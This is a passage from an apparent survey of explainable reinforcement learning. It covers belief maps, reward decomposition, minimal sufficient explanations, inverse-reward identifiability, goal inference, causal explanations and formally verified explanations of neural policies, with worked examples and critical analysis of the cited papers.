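The problem can also arise when one route is better than the other. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These values are similar and don't show that one path has a single late reward and the other a series of earlier ones.

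### Recording the expected future during training

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to learn a second table, called a belief map, alongside the Q values. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ holds the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit every state-action pair after taking $a$ in $s$. Q-learning, a common training method, improves its estimates after each step, and the belief map gets a matching update:

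$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',m)\big]$$

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, \mathbf{H}(s',m)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s'$ the next state and $m$ the action with the highest Q value there. $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the pair $(s,a)$ and zeros elsewhere. The map update adds a visit where the Q update adds a reward. The map does not affect the Q values, so the agent learns what it would have learned without the map.

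Suppose the agent in the example takes the up-up route in two runs, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and all entries starting at zero. Its Q value for going up from the start is then 0.5. The belief map for that move contains 0.75 visits to the move itself and 0.25 visits to the second upward move. Only the second move earns a reward, which is 2, so the map gives $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, the same as the Q value. With more runs along this route, both entries approach 1 and the Q value approaches 2. The map then shows that this value came from the up-up route.

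In general, a belief map is consistent with the Q values if multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and adding up the results gives the Q value:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{R} = Q(s,a) \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The proof assumes that each reward depends only on the state and action, and that both tables start at zero. At the start, both sides of the equation are 0. If the equation holds before an update, then afterwards

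$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{H}_{\text{new}}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{R} &= (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{R} + \alpha\,\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot\mathbf{R} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',m)\cdot\mathbf{R}\big] \\
&= (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',m)\big] = Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

No other entry changes, so the equation holds throughout training. (The published proof for Q-learning drops $\gamma$ from one line, but the supplement's proof for a related method includes it.)

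A consistent map can still be false. For example, a map that replaced the second upward move with the second downward move would also give $1 \times 2 = 2$. The belief map is right because its updates follow the same transitions and assume the same next actions as the Q updates. Yau and colleagues checked the equation numerically in their experiments, which can reveal programming errors but cannot rule out a false map.

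The guarantee also fails for neural networks, which start from random weights instead of zeros. Yau and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the map for deep agents. The results resembled those from tables but were fuzzier. Yau and colleagues warn that the method could attribute the wrong intention to a deep agent.

Subtracting one action's map from another's shows which future states the choice between them affects. In a taxi task, the difference showed two equally good routes, a natural case of the ambiguity in the theorem. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

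### What two blackjack agents learned to expect

In blackjack, a player can take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"), and loses if their total goes over 21 ("going bust"). Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past experience. In their example, the player has 7 and the dealer's visible card is a 5. For each agent, they plotted the belief map for hitting beside a forward simulation, which runs the finished policy to see which states follow.

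The poorly trained agent's belief map gave more weight to going bust, and this agent tended to stick early. A single card can't take a total of 7 over 21, so the expected busts must come from later cards. A simulation can reveal that the agent sticks early, but the belief map also suggests that it does so because its limited experience made further cards look too dangerous. The comparison illustrates the point with one hand, and the paper gives no figures for how far the maps and simulations differed.

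"Belief" is also a loose word here, because the agent uses its Q values to choose whether to hit and never uses the map. The map records the experience behind those values.

### What a policy and a simulator can recover

The theorem in Yau and colleagues' paper supports the claim that a value alone does not determine a future. This is narrower than their conclusion that no post-hoc method could produce explanations of this kind. In the two-route example, anyone who can run the policy will see which way it goes. Even without running it, the complete table of Q values is nearly enough to predict the route. If the agent goes up first, its next two options have Q values of 2 and 1, so it will go up again. The table omits only how the agent breaks the tie at the start.

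A simulator can therefore predict what will happen if the agent takes a given action, but the prediction may differ from what the agent learned to expect. If the can-collecting robot gets its better battery after training, a simulation will show that one in ten searches on a low battery ends in a rescue, while a belief map from training would still reflect a rate of about one in two. An operator needs the simulation to forecast what will happen, and the belief map to understand why the robot still goes to its charger.

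The learning method can also cause a mismatch, and so can a replay buffer, which stores past experience for the agent to learn from repeatedly. In a pole-balancing task, Yau and colleagues found that the belief map covered a wider range of futures than the simulation. The task involves no chance, so a simulation from one starting point always ends the same way. But the agent observed only rounded positions and speeds, so many different starting points looked the same to it.

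The expected future can sometimes be recovered even if nobody recorded it during training. With a complete training log, an engineer could rebuild the belief map by repeating the updates in their original order. Without a log, the engineer could retrain the agent. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to predict the reward at each future step separately, with little effect on their scores. Other methods split the value by type of reward. However, a retrained agent may score as well as the original but predict different rewards, so its predictions are weak evidence about the original.

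### Recovering plans and expectations after training

A network's internal activations can contain information about the future that its outputs don't show. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in model of the game. After training, the researchers fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to its activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions formed connected routes to the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the plans decoded from its activations became more accurate.

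They then altered the activations to represent a different plan. In levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, the agent normally takes the short one. The alterations made it solve the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer of the network, compared with 28% to 34% for random alterations of similar size. When the choice was between two routes for pushing a box, the alterations succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

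This is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can recover intentions after training. It does not contradict the theorem, because activations contain more than values. The result is limited because Sokoban involves no chance, so a single plan can describe the whole future, whereas a blackjack agent's expectations cover many possible hands. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

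Some expectations can be recovered from a policy without looking inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept many different goals. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. A competent agent tends to choose the goal it has a better chance of achieving, so a series of such choices reveals how likely each transition is. If the agent's success rate is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for goals with up to $n$ stages, the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ is limited by

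$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has probability 0.5, the estimate from an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 101 stages is off by at most about 0.075. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate goals may contain no information about these probabilities.

The bound concerns how the world really works, which may differ from what the agent expects. To recover the agent's own expectations, Richens and colleagues assume that it performs well according to its own model rather than in reality, and the same procedure then recovers that model. But this assumption is hard to check, because poor choices may come from a wrong model or from poor planning. The procedure also can't be used on an agent trained for one fixed task, such as the delivery robot, because it relies on the agent's choices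 when given other goals.

### Best, worst and most probable scenarios

A simulator may produce thousands of different futures, and nobody wants to watch them all. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, propose showing three of them. Each is a scenario, a sequence of $k$ actions and the states they lead to under the current policy. The best case gives the highest reward at the end of the sequence, the worst case gives the lowest, and the most probable scenario maximizes

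$$\Pr(\sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi(a_{i-1} \mid s_{i-1})\, p(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_{i-1})$$

The user can exclude far-fetched scenarios by setting two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Every transition must then be at least $\alpha$ times as probable as the most probable transition at that point, and every action at least $\beta$ times as probable as the most probable action.

Finding these scenarios can be very hard. If every step has 10 possible results, there are a million scenarios of six steps. Saulières and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in the length $k$ (for the most probable scenario, this requires $\alpha < 1$). This means that, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no algorithm can solve it in at most $f(k) \cdot N^c$ computational steps, where $N$ is the size of the problem's description, $c$ is a constant, and $f$ depends only on $k$.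 Such an algorithm could still be slow for long scenarios, but for any fixed length, its running time would grow only polynomially with $N$.

The proof turns the problem of finding a clique, which is known to be hard, into a search for a worst case. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. In the constructed task, the agent tries to stand still while the environment moves it along random links. After $k$ steps, its reward is the number of links missing among the $k+1$ visited points. A scenario gives the lowest possible reward, 0, exactly when these points form a clique. A fast method for finding the worst case would therefore also find cliques quickly.

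In this construction, the state includes a list of every point visited so far, so the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the network. The result therefore doesn't rule out exact answers when a program can list all the states. The program can step through the scenario, track which states are reachable, and choose the best or worst ending.

For larger tasks, Saulières and colleagues train the environment as if it were another agent. They train a hostile environment to choose transitions that hurt the agent, and a favourable one to choose transitions that help it. Producing a scenario then takes time proportional to $k$. For the most probable scenario, they take the most likely transition at each step, which can miss the scenario with the highest overall probability. Suppose one transition has a probability of 0.6 and is followed by ten equally likely transitions, while another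 has a probability of 0.4 and is followed by only one. The first gives two-step scenarios with a probability of 0.06 each, and the second gives one with a probability of 0.4.

They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in which the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. They scored each worst-case scenario by the share of 10,000 random runs that turned out no worse, and each best-case scenario by the share that turned out no better. Every score was 1 on a 4 × 4 map, and the average was about 0.83 on an 8 × 8 map. In a task with four drones and a random wind, the averages were 0.94 for the worst case and 0.92 for the best. In one worst-case example, the wind made two of the drones crash.

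These scores may miss rare disasters, because 10,000 random runs might not include one. Both lake maps are small enough for an exact calculation, which would have been a stricter test. The label "most probable" can also be misleading. On the lake, each possible slip is equally likely, so any particular sequence of five moves has a probability of only 1 in 243.

The hostile environment can also help test a policy. On a map designed to allow a safe route, the hostile environment learned nothing, because the policy never took the agent anywhere it could be pushed into a hole. Saulières and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of a good policy. The evidence would be stronger with an exact check, since a hostile environment may also fail because it was trained badly. They acknowledge that their scenarios are less reliable for states that the agent rarely visits.

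### Stating an aim as a formula

Scenarios show where a policy may lead but leave the viewer to infer its aim. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead express the aim in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "eventually" and "globally" (meaning at all times) to ordinary logic. Their explanations have the form

$$\phi = \mathcal{F}(\phi_F) \wedge \mathcal{G}(\phi_G)$$

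The agent must eventually achieve $\phi_F$ while keeping $\phi_G$ true throughout. For a parking car, $\phi_F$ could be "the car is at its parking space" and $\phi_G$ "the car is not touching a wall or another car".

Yuasa and colleagues train a new policy for each candidate formula and compare its action probabilities with those of the original policy. They do this rather than count the runs that satisfy a formula, because counting would favour vague formulas that almost any behaviour satisfies. The comparison gives more weight to states in which the original policy strongly prefers one action. The search changes one part of the formula at a time and keeps changes that improve the match.

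The first tests used policies trained to satisfy a known formula. The method found that formula in two of ten searches in a capture-the-flag game, three of eight in the parking task and, according to the results table, six of eight in a robot navigation task. The best match across all searches was correct in all three tasks, so running several searches helps. But in these tests the correct formula was always among the candidates, and the original policy was trained by the same procedure as the policies it was compared with.

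The results were less convincing for a navigation policy trained with an ordinary reward, which reached its goal about 60% of the time. The method's best explanation was that the robot eventually reaches the goal or is clear of a vase, and always stays out of hazards. Its divergence from the original policy was $3.0501 \times 10^{-4}$. The runner-up, at $3.0504 \times 10^{-4}$, was that the robot is eventually away from the goal, and is never in a hazard and at the vase at the same time. Almost any policy would satisfy this formula. A robot that starts away from the goal and the vase satisfies the "eventually" part of both formulas before it moves, so neither shows that reaching the goal is an aim.

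Yuasa and colleagues consider their best explanation reasonable because the policy often missed the goal and had no penalty for hitting the vase. But the measure separated very different formulas by only a tiny gap, which suggests that it could not identify the right one. The method also needs a person to supply the basic conditions, such as "at the goal", and the computation it requires grows exponentially with their number. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses temporal logic with probabilities to describe how policies differ. This is a more modest task than identifying a policy's aim, and a user can check the answer by testing whether the formula holds for each policy.

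### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

An aim can also be expressed as a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Usually more than one would. For example, if every reward were zero, every policy would be optimal, so this reward function is consistent with any behaviour.

Less trivial alternatives come from potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and change the reward to

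$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the first one. The return from the starting state $s_0$ changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, provided the potential is zero at the end of the run or discounting makes it vanish. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. In the two-route example, let $\Phi$ be 5 at the upper position and 0 elsewhere. The agent now gets 5 points for going up first and loses them on its next move. The new rewards make the upper position look valuable, but the two best routes still earn 2 points each. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this classic result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

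How much behaviour reveals depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives a precise definition. Let $f$ be the assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and let $T$ be a set of changes to rewards. Then $f$ determines the reward "up to $T$" if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \iff R_2 = t(R_1) \ \text{ for some } t \in T$$

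An optimal can-collecting robot recharges when its battery is low whether the penalty for a rescue is 3 points or 30, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which penalty applies. If the robot sometimes made mistakes, but made worse ones less often, it would search on a low battery more rarely when the penalty is 30, and the observer could tell the difference. The observer still couldn't detect potential shaping, because shaping changes the Q values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

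According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this ambiguity need not matter if the purpose is to compute an optimal policy and all the remaining reward functions lead to the same one. It matters more for an explanation, because an operator thinking of overriding the robot needs to know which penalty applies.

Observing optimal behaviour in several environments can narrow down the possibilities. With the better battery, searching on a low charge becomes optimal if the penalty is 3, but recharging is still better if the penalty is 30. But this test works only if the robot adapts to the new battery. If it keeps following its old policy, it will recharge in both cases, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the penalty is high. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*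 (2026), such experiments can in principle identify a goal under the assumptions that the agent is optimal and adapts perfectly to new environments, and that the observer sees everything and can design the tests.

### Inferring goals in practice

It is difficult to infer an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour alone. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four models that infer an agent's goal from its path. The best model ranked the right goal first in 14% of cases after seeing a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 56% after all of it. It did about as well with agents that were not in its training data.

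*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the goal as given and measures how fully an agent uses its abilities to pursue it. The measure is 0 for an agent that does no better than random choice and 1 for an agent that does as well as its abilities allow. If random choice earns 0 points and the agent's abilities would allow 8, an agent that earns 6 points has a goal-directedness of 0.75. The measure separates lack of effort from lack of skill, but it can't identify an unknown goal.

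*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Rewards are not unique, so the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal, which supports part of this argument. But we can still test the descriptions against each other wherever they imply different actions, as with the robot's new battery.

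Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty by choosing the goals themselves. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) trains a separate agent for each of several goals, then asks people to identify an agent's goal from a state and an explanation. The correct answer is the goal used in training. But an agent may have learned to pursue something else, in which case an explanation that accurately describes its behaviour could lead people to an answer marked wrong.

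## How little an explanation may contain and still suffice

Expected futures, aims, rewards and state features give an explainer far more material than a reader can use. An operator who asks why the can-collecting robot went to its charger needs only a few facts, but they must account for the choice. A sufficient explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the choice even if everything else varies within stated limits. A minimal one also contains no unnecessary facts.

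The limits define what the omitted facts may be. Researchers have set them in different ways, and one well-known definition of a complete explanation includes none.

### Assuming the worst about what is left out

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain why an action is optimal in an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are known. They write the value of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from the current state $s_0$ as a sum with one term per state:

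$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda(s)\,\rho(s)$$

Here $\lambda(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$, much like an entry in a belief map, and $\rho(s)$ is the reward for the policy's action in $s$. Each term can become a sentence, such as "recharging is likely to lead to a high battery about 7.6 times".

An explanation is sufficient if the $k$ terms it includes prove that every other action is worse. The omitted terms keep their expected visits, but each visit counts as if it earned the lowest reward in the model, $\underline{r}$:

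$$V_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{i \le k} \lambda(s_i)\,\rho(s_i) + \sum_{i > k} \lambda(s_i)\,\underline{r} \;>\; Q^{\pi^*}(s_0,a) \qquad \text{for every other action } a$$

To find the shortest such explanation, the program calculates how much each term would raise this total, which is $\lambda(s_i)\,(\rho(s_i) - \underline{r})$. It then adds terms, starting with the largest increase, until the inequality holds.

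If the can-collecting robot starts with a low battery, its optimal policy leads to 7.63 expected visits to the high-battery state, worth 2 cans each, and 2.37 to the low-battery state, worth nothing. The lowest expected reward in the model is −0.5, for searching on a low battery. An explanation that mentions only the high-battery state therefore proves a value of at least $7.63 \times 2 - 2.37 \times 0.5 \approx 14.07$. This is more than the 13.99 for searching but less than the 14.73 for waiting, so the explanation has to mention both states.

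Khan and colleagues take a long explanation as a sign that another action is nearly as good, which is true of waiting here but not in general. Suppose searching were the only alternative and the penalty for a rescue rose from 3 to 30. Recharging would then beat searching by almost 15 points instead of 1.3. But the lowest reward would fall to −14 and the high-battery term would guarantee a value of only about −18, so the explanation would need a second term even though the choice had become clearer.

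One term per state is too many for a large model, so Khan and colleagues use one term for all states that earn the same amount of one kind of reward. They tested this on a course-advising model for students with 117.4 million states but only four possible terms. One term was enough in 134 starting states, and two were enough in the other 48. In a model that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, explanations needed between two and six of 19 terms. Each explanation took one to four seconds to compute on a laptop, once the optimal policy was known.

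The sentence a student reads may not convey the proof, which is about the numbers. One explanation recommends two courses because they lead to completing the required six about 0.86 times, "which is as high as any other action". It includes neither the rewards nor the values of the alternatives, so a student can't work out from it that these courses are best.

Khan and colleagues showed three such explanations to each of 37 students. In 59% of cases the students understood the explanation without further information, and many of the others asked for the expected visits under other actions. Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases and changed their minds in 9 of them. This shows that the explanations were persuasive, but not that the students could follow the proof.

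### Weighing advantages against disadvantages

Many reward functions add up several kinds of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to estimate a separate Q value for each kind, so that $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$. They can then compare two actions type by type:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose a version of the delivery robot has four types of reward and prefers the main corridor to the service corridor.

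| Reward type | Difference in favour of the main corridor |
|---|---|
| Time | +6 |
| Battery use | +3 |
| People passed | −4 |
| Floor wear | −1 |

The main corridor is better by 4 points overall. Its disadvantages add up to $d = 4 + 1 = 5$. The positive half of the minimal explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all of them:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

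Time alone is enough, because 6 is more than 5. The robot would still prefer the main corridor if that route saved no battery power.

A second set, $\text{MSX}^-$, contains the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds $v$, the total left after removing the smallest advantage from $\text{MSX}^+$. Here $\text{MSX}^+$ has only one member, so $v = 6 - 6 = 0$. Either disadvantage alone exceeds 0, and the rule selects the larger one, people passed. The explanation is then: "The main corridor saves enough time to outweigh all its drawbacks, the main one being the people in it."

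If an action is better on every type of reward, $d$ is 0. Juozapaitis and colleagues state that both sets are then empty, but the strict inequality in their definition still requires one advantage.

They point out that their explanations tend to be shorter than those of Khan and colleagues, who assume the worst about anything omitted. Their own explanations use the agent's estimates for the disadvantages and count omitted advantages as zero. The guarantee is also narrower, because it covers only two actions. An operator who wants to know why the robot took the main corridor rather than either of two alternatives needs two explanations, which may cite different advantages.

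The answer also depends on how the designer divides the reward, even when the robot's behaviour stays the same. If time and people passed were a single type called "journey quality", the differences would be +2, +3 and −1, and the explanation would cite battery use instead of time. If the designer split time into walking and waiting at doors, worth +3 each, there would be three advantages of +3, and any two would outweigh the disadvantages. The rule breaks such ties by lexicographic order, so the names of the reward types could decide which explanation the operator reads.

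The separate Q values are accurate only if they all assume the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore update each one using the next action with the highest total:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\big], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

The estimates provably converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. The proof does not cover neural networks.

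An earlier method called HRA computes a separate Q value for each type of reward, as if the agent's later actions would maximize that type alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its Q value for gold was based on later fetching gold, and its Q value for treasure on later fetching the treasure, so walking into the wall appeared to lead to both. An explanation based on these values correctly accounts for the choice, because the agent did act on them, but it is wrong about what will happen next.

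The method also showed what influenced the decisions of an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft safely. Near the landing site, its decisions depended mostly on bonuses that designers had added to speed up learning, such as those for low speed and closeness to the pad, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Saulières lists several later works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

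Agents have to learn the separate values during training. For an existing policy, an engineer who knows the reward types could simulate the policy to estimate the return from each type, though the results may not match what the agent learned to expect.

### Keeping the two ends of a causal chain

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) base their definition on how people explain events, largely by cause and effect. A person first draws a graph of variables, in which each arrow means that one variable affects another when the agent takes a certain action. During training, a program estimates the size of these effects by fitting equations to the agent's experience.

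A complete explanation follows the arrows from the variable that the action directly changes to the variables that bring reward, and gives the value of every variable on the way. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the first variable, the reward variables and those immediately before them. For example, recharging a delivery robot might raise its charge, which extends its range, which lets it reach more parcels and so deliver more. The minimally complete explanation leaves out the range.

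An explanation is "complete" here if its chain has no missing link, even if the facts do not guarantee the action. In the running example, from the strategy game *StarCraft II*, building supply depots and building barracks both lead to more units, and then to more destroyed enemy units and buildings. The chain for one action therefore gives no reason to prefer it to the other.

Madumal and colleagues deal with this by comparing the two chains when a user asks "why not build barracks?". Their model estimates the conditions under which the agent would have built barracks, and the explanation reports what differs from the actual state. The agent has one supply depot, and the model's figure is three. The answer is that the agent wants more supply depots so that it can destroy more enemy units and buildings. (The formal definition asks for an overlap between the chains, but the text and the example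 both use the differences.)

The reliability of such an answer depends on how well the model matches the agent. Madumal and colleagues tested this by using their equations to predict the agent's next action. The best of three kinds of equation was right 94.7% of the time in *StarCraft II*, 74.2% in a taxi task and 56.9% for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the model can't handle accurately.

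They also had 120 people watch clips of the *StarCraft II* agent and then predict its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the relevant variables (p = 0.034), but they did not significantly increase trust. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the gains are modest.

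The study doesn't settle how much an explanation can leave out, because no group saw complete explanations to compare with the minimally complete ones. It also doesn't test Khan and colleagues' method for choosing a sufficient set of sentences, because the relevant-variable explanations took only a sentence template from their work.

Two later methods do not need a person to draw the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from data, although someone must first divide the environment into separate variables. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) builds causal models from the parts of the MDP. For some MDPs, including those with a fixed number of steps, its results are exact except for the rounding of continuous values.

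### Proving that certain inputs force the actions

A neural network is a mathematical function, so a program can sometimes prove which inputs determine its output. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, apply this idea to policies. For one decision, a set of inputs $E$ explains why network $N$ chose action $a$ on input $v$ if

$$\forall x: \quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow N(x) = a$$

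The set $E$ is sufficient if every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $E$ leads to the same action. A program called a verifier checks this by looking for an exception or proving that none exists.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate the difference between minimal and minimum explanations with a network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1, all currently 1. Fixing the first two inputs forces the output, but fixing only one of them does not. Fixing the third input alone also forces it. Both sets of fixed inputs are minimal explanations, meaning that neither contains an input it could do without. Only the second is a minimum explanation, meaning that no other explanation has fewer inputs.

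For a run of $k$ steps, the explanation is a list of sets $(E_1, \dots, E_k)$, one for each step. Fixing these inputs must force all $k$ actions. The definition also uses a transition relation $T$, which says which states can follow one another:

$$\left.\begin{aligned} &T \text{ allows the move from } x_i \text{ to } x_{i+1} \text{ under } N(x_i) && \text{for all } i < k \\ &x_i^j = s_i^j && \text{for all } j \in E_i,\ i \le k \end{aligned}\right\} \implies N(x_i) = a_i \ \text{ for all } i \le k$$

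This must hold for every sequence of states $x_1, \dots, x_k$. Here $s_i^j$ is the value that input $j$ actually had at step $i$.

### Why single-step explanations do not add up

Explaining each action separately and joining the results can produce an explanation with unnecessary parts. Suppose the third input of the tiny network never changes from one step to the next, and the network chooses the same action twice. The smallest explanation of each step is the third input, so the joined explanation lists it twice. The second mention is unnecessary because fixing the input at the first step also fixes it at the second. The joined explanation is still sufficient, but it suggests that the agent relied on two separate pieces of information.

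*Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) gives a more confusing example. Yvette has to drive through a toll gate and has neither cash nor a pass. The policy sends her to a cash machine, has her withdraw money and then sends her to the toll gate. Taken separately, the first action depends on her having no cash and the last on her having some. If these conditions were joined in one list, anyone who read it as a description of her circumstances would find a contradiction.

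Selvey and colleagues avoid this by explaining the whole sequence with facts about the starting state: Yvette is at home with no pass or cash, and the weather is sunny. The explanation can leave out the cash she has later, because withdrawing it guarantees that she has it. It includes the weather because in other weather this policy would have her buy a pass online while at the cash machine, which a user may well question.

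Their method updates the chosen facts after each action. They prove that the facts explain the whole sequence exactly when the updated facts force the right action at every step. The verifier can therefore check one step at a time, and needs at most about $n \times m$ checks for $n$ steps and $m$ variables. This relies on a known model in which the effect of every action is certain.

### Searching for a multi-step explanation

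Checking the whole run at once would require the verifier to analyse $k$ copies of the network, so Bassan and colleagues also use a method that checks one step at a time. It starts with every input fixed at every step. It then frees one input at the first step and uses the verifier to check whether the first action could change. If the action could change, the input is fixed again; otherwise it stays free. The method repeats this for each remaining input at the first step, then moves to the second step, where it considers only the states allowed by the inputs still fixed at the first, and so on to the end. Each check involves only one copy of the network because the inputs fixed earlier already guarantee the earlier actions.

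Suppose the method tries the tiny network's inputs in order. It frees the first and second inputs, keeps the third, and frees everything at the second step. If it had tried the third input first, it would have freed that one and kept the other two. Both explanations are minimal, but the order determines which one the user gets.

Finding the explanation with the fewest inputs takes more work. Bassan and colleagues first collect contrastive examples, which are sets of inputs that could change at least one action if altered. Every sufficient explanation must fix at least one input from each of these sets, or an action could change. In the tiny network, the smallest contrastive examples are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The smallest set that shares an input with both is {3}, which is the minimum explanation.

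For longer runs, the method finds contrastive examples at one step and works backwards to check whether the agent could reach the altered state. Some alterations are possible on their own, while others require changes at earlier steps. The method discards any alterations that the transition relation rules out.

The tests used a grid world and a simplified model of TurtleBot, a wheeled robot. Runs had up to 14 steps, with eight or nine inputs per step. The table gives the average size and time for the runs each method finished, followed by the share of runs it finished.

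| Method | Guarantee | Grid world | TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the smallest single-step explanations | Sufficient | 35 inputs, 4 s, 98.3% | 17 inputs, 77 s, 100% |
| Free inputs step by step | No input is removable | 18 inputs, 1 s, 99.7% | 6 inputs, 764 s, 97.1% |
| Check the whole run at once | Fewest inputs | 14 inputs, 405 s, 29.8% | 6 inputs, 2,228 s, 27.1% |
| Use contrastive examples | Fewest inputs | 7 inputs, 39 s, 99.7% | 5 inputs, 267 s, 96.8% |

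Joining single-step explanations produced sets of inputs several times larger than necessary. In one eight-step run through the grid world, five inputs were enough to determine the whole path: some of the agent's readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

The explanation sizes for the grid world are hard to reconcile, however. Two methods are supposed to find the fewest possible inputs, but one averages 14 and the other 7. The first finished fewer runs, but that could account for the gap only if the runs it didn't finish needed about four or five inputs on average, and the smallest explanation in any run had five. The TurtleBot figures don't have this problem.

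The networks were also very small, with two layers of 8 neurons in the grid world and two layers of 32 for TurtleBot. Checking a network is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. Bassan and colleagues allowed up to three hours for each step of a run. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) applies abstraction and refinement to provable explanations. In verification, this generally means analysing a simplified system first and restoring detail where necessary.

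Bassan and colleagues also used two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, to select as many inputs as their own smallest explanation contained. The selected inputs were sufficient in 2% to 23% of single-step cases and in at most about 2% of longer runs. This is a harsh test, because one extra input might have made some of the sets sufficient, and because attribution scores measure how much inputs contribute to an action, not whether they guarantee it. Still, the results show that the top few inputs in an attribution can't be assumed to be enough to force the action.

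The proofs depend on the transition relation including every change that can happen. If it leaves some out, such as an obstacle moving, the guarantee may fail. Allowing changes that never happen may make the explanation longer than necessary, but it remains sufficient.

### When there is more than one minimal answer

The definitions promise different things, and each can give several answers in its own way.

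| Definition | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Why the answer can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The action beats every alternative, even if omitted terms earn the lowest reward | A correct MDP and an optimal policy | Two terms may contribute equally |
| Juozapaitis and colleagues | The advantages cited outweigh all disadvantages relative to one alternative | Separate Q values for each reward type | Ties, and different divisions of the reward |
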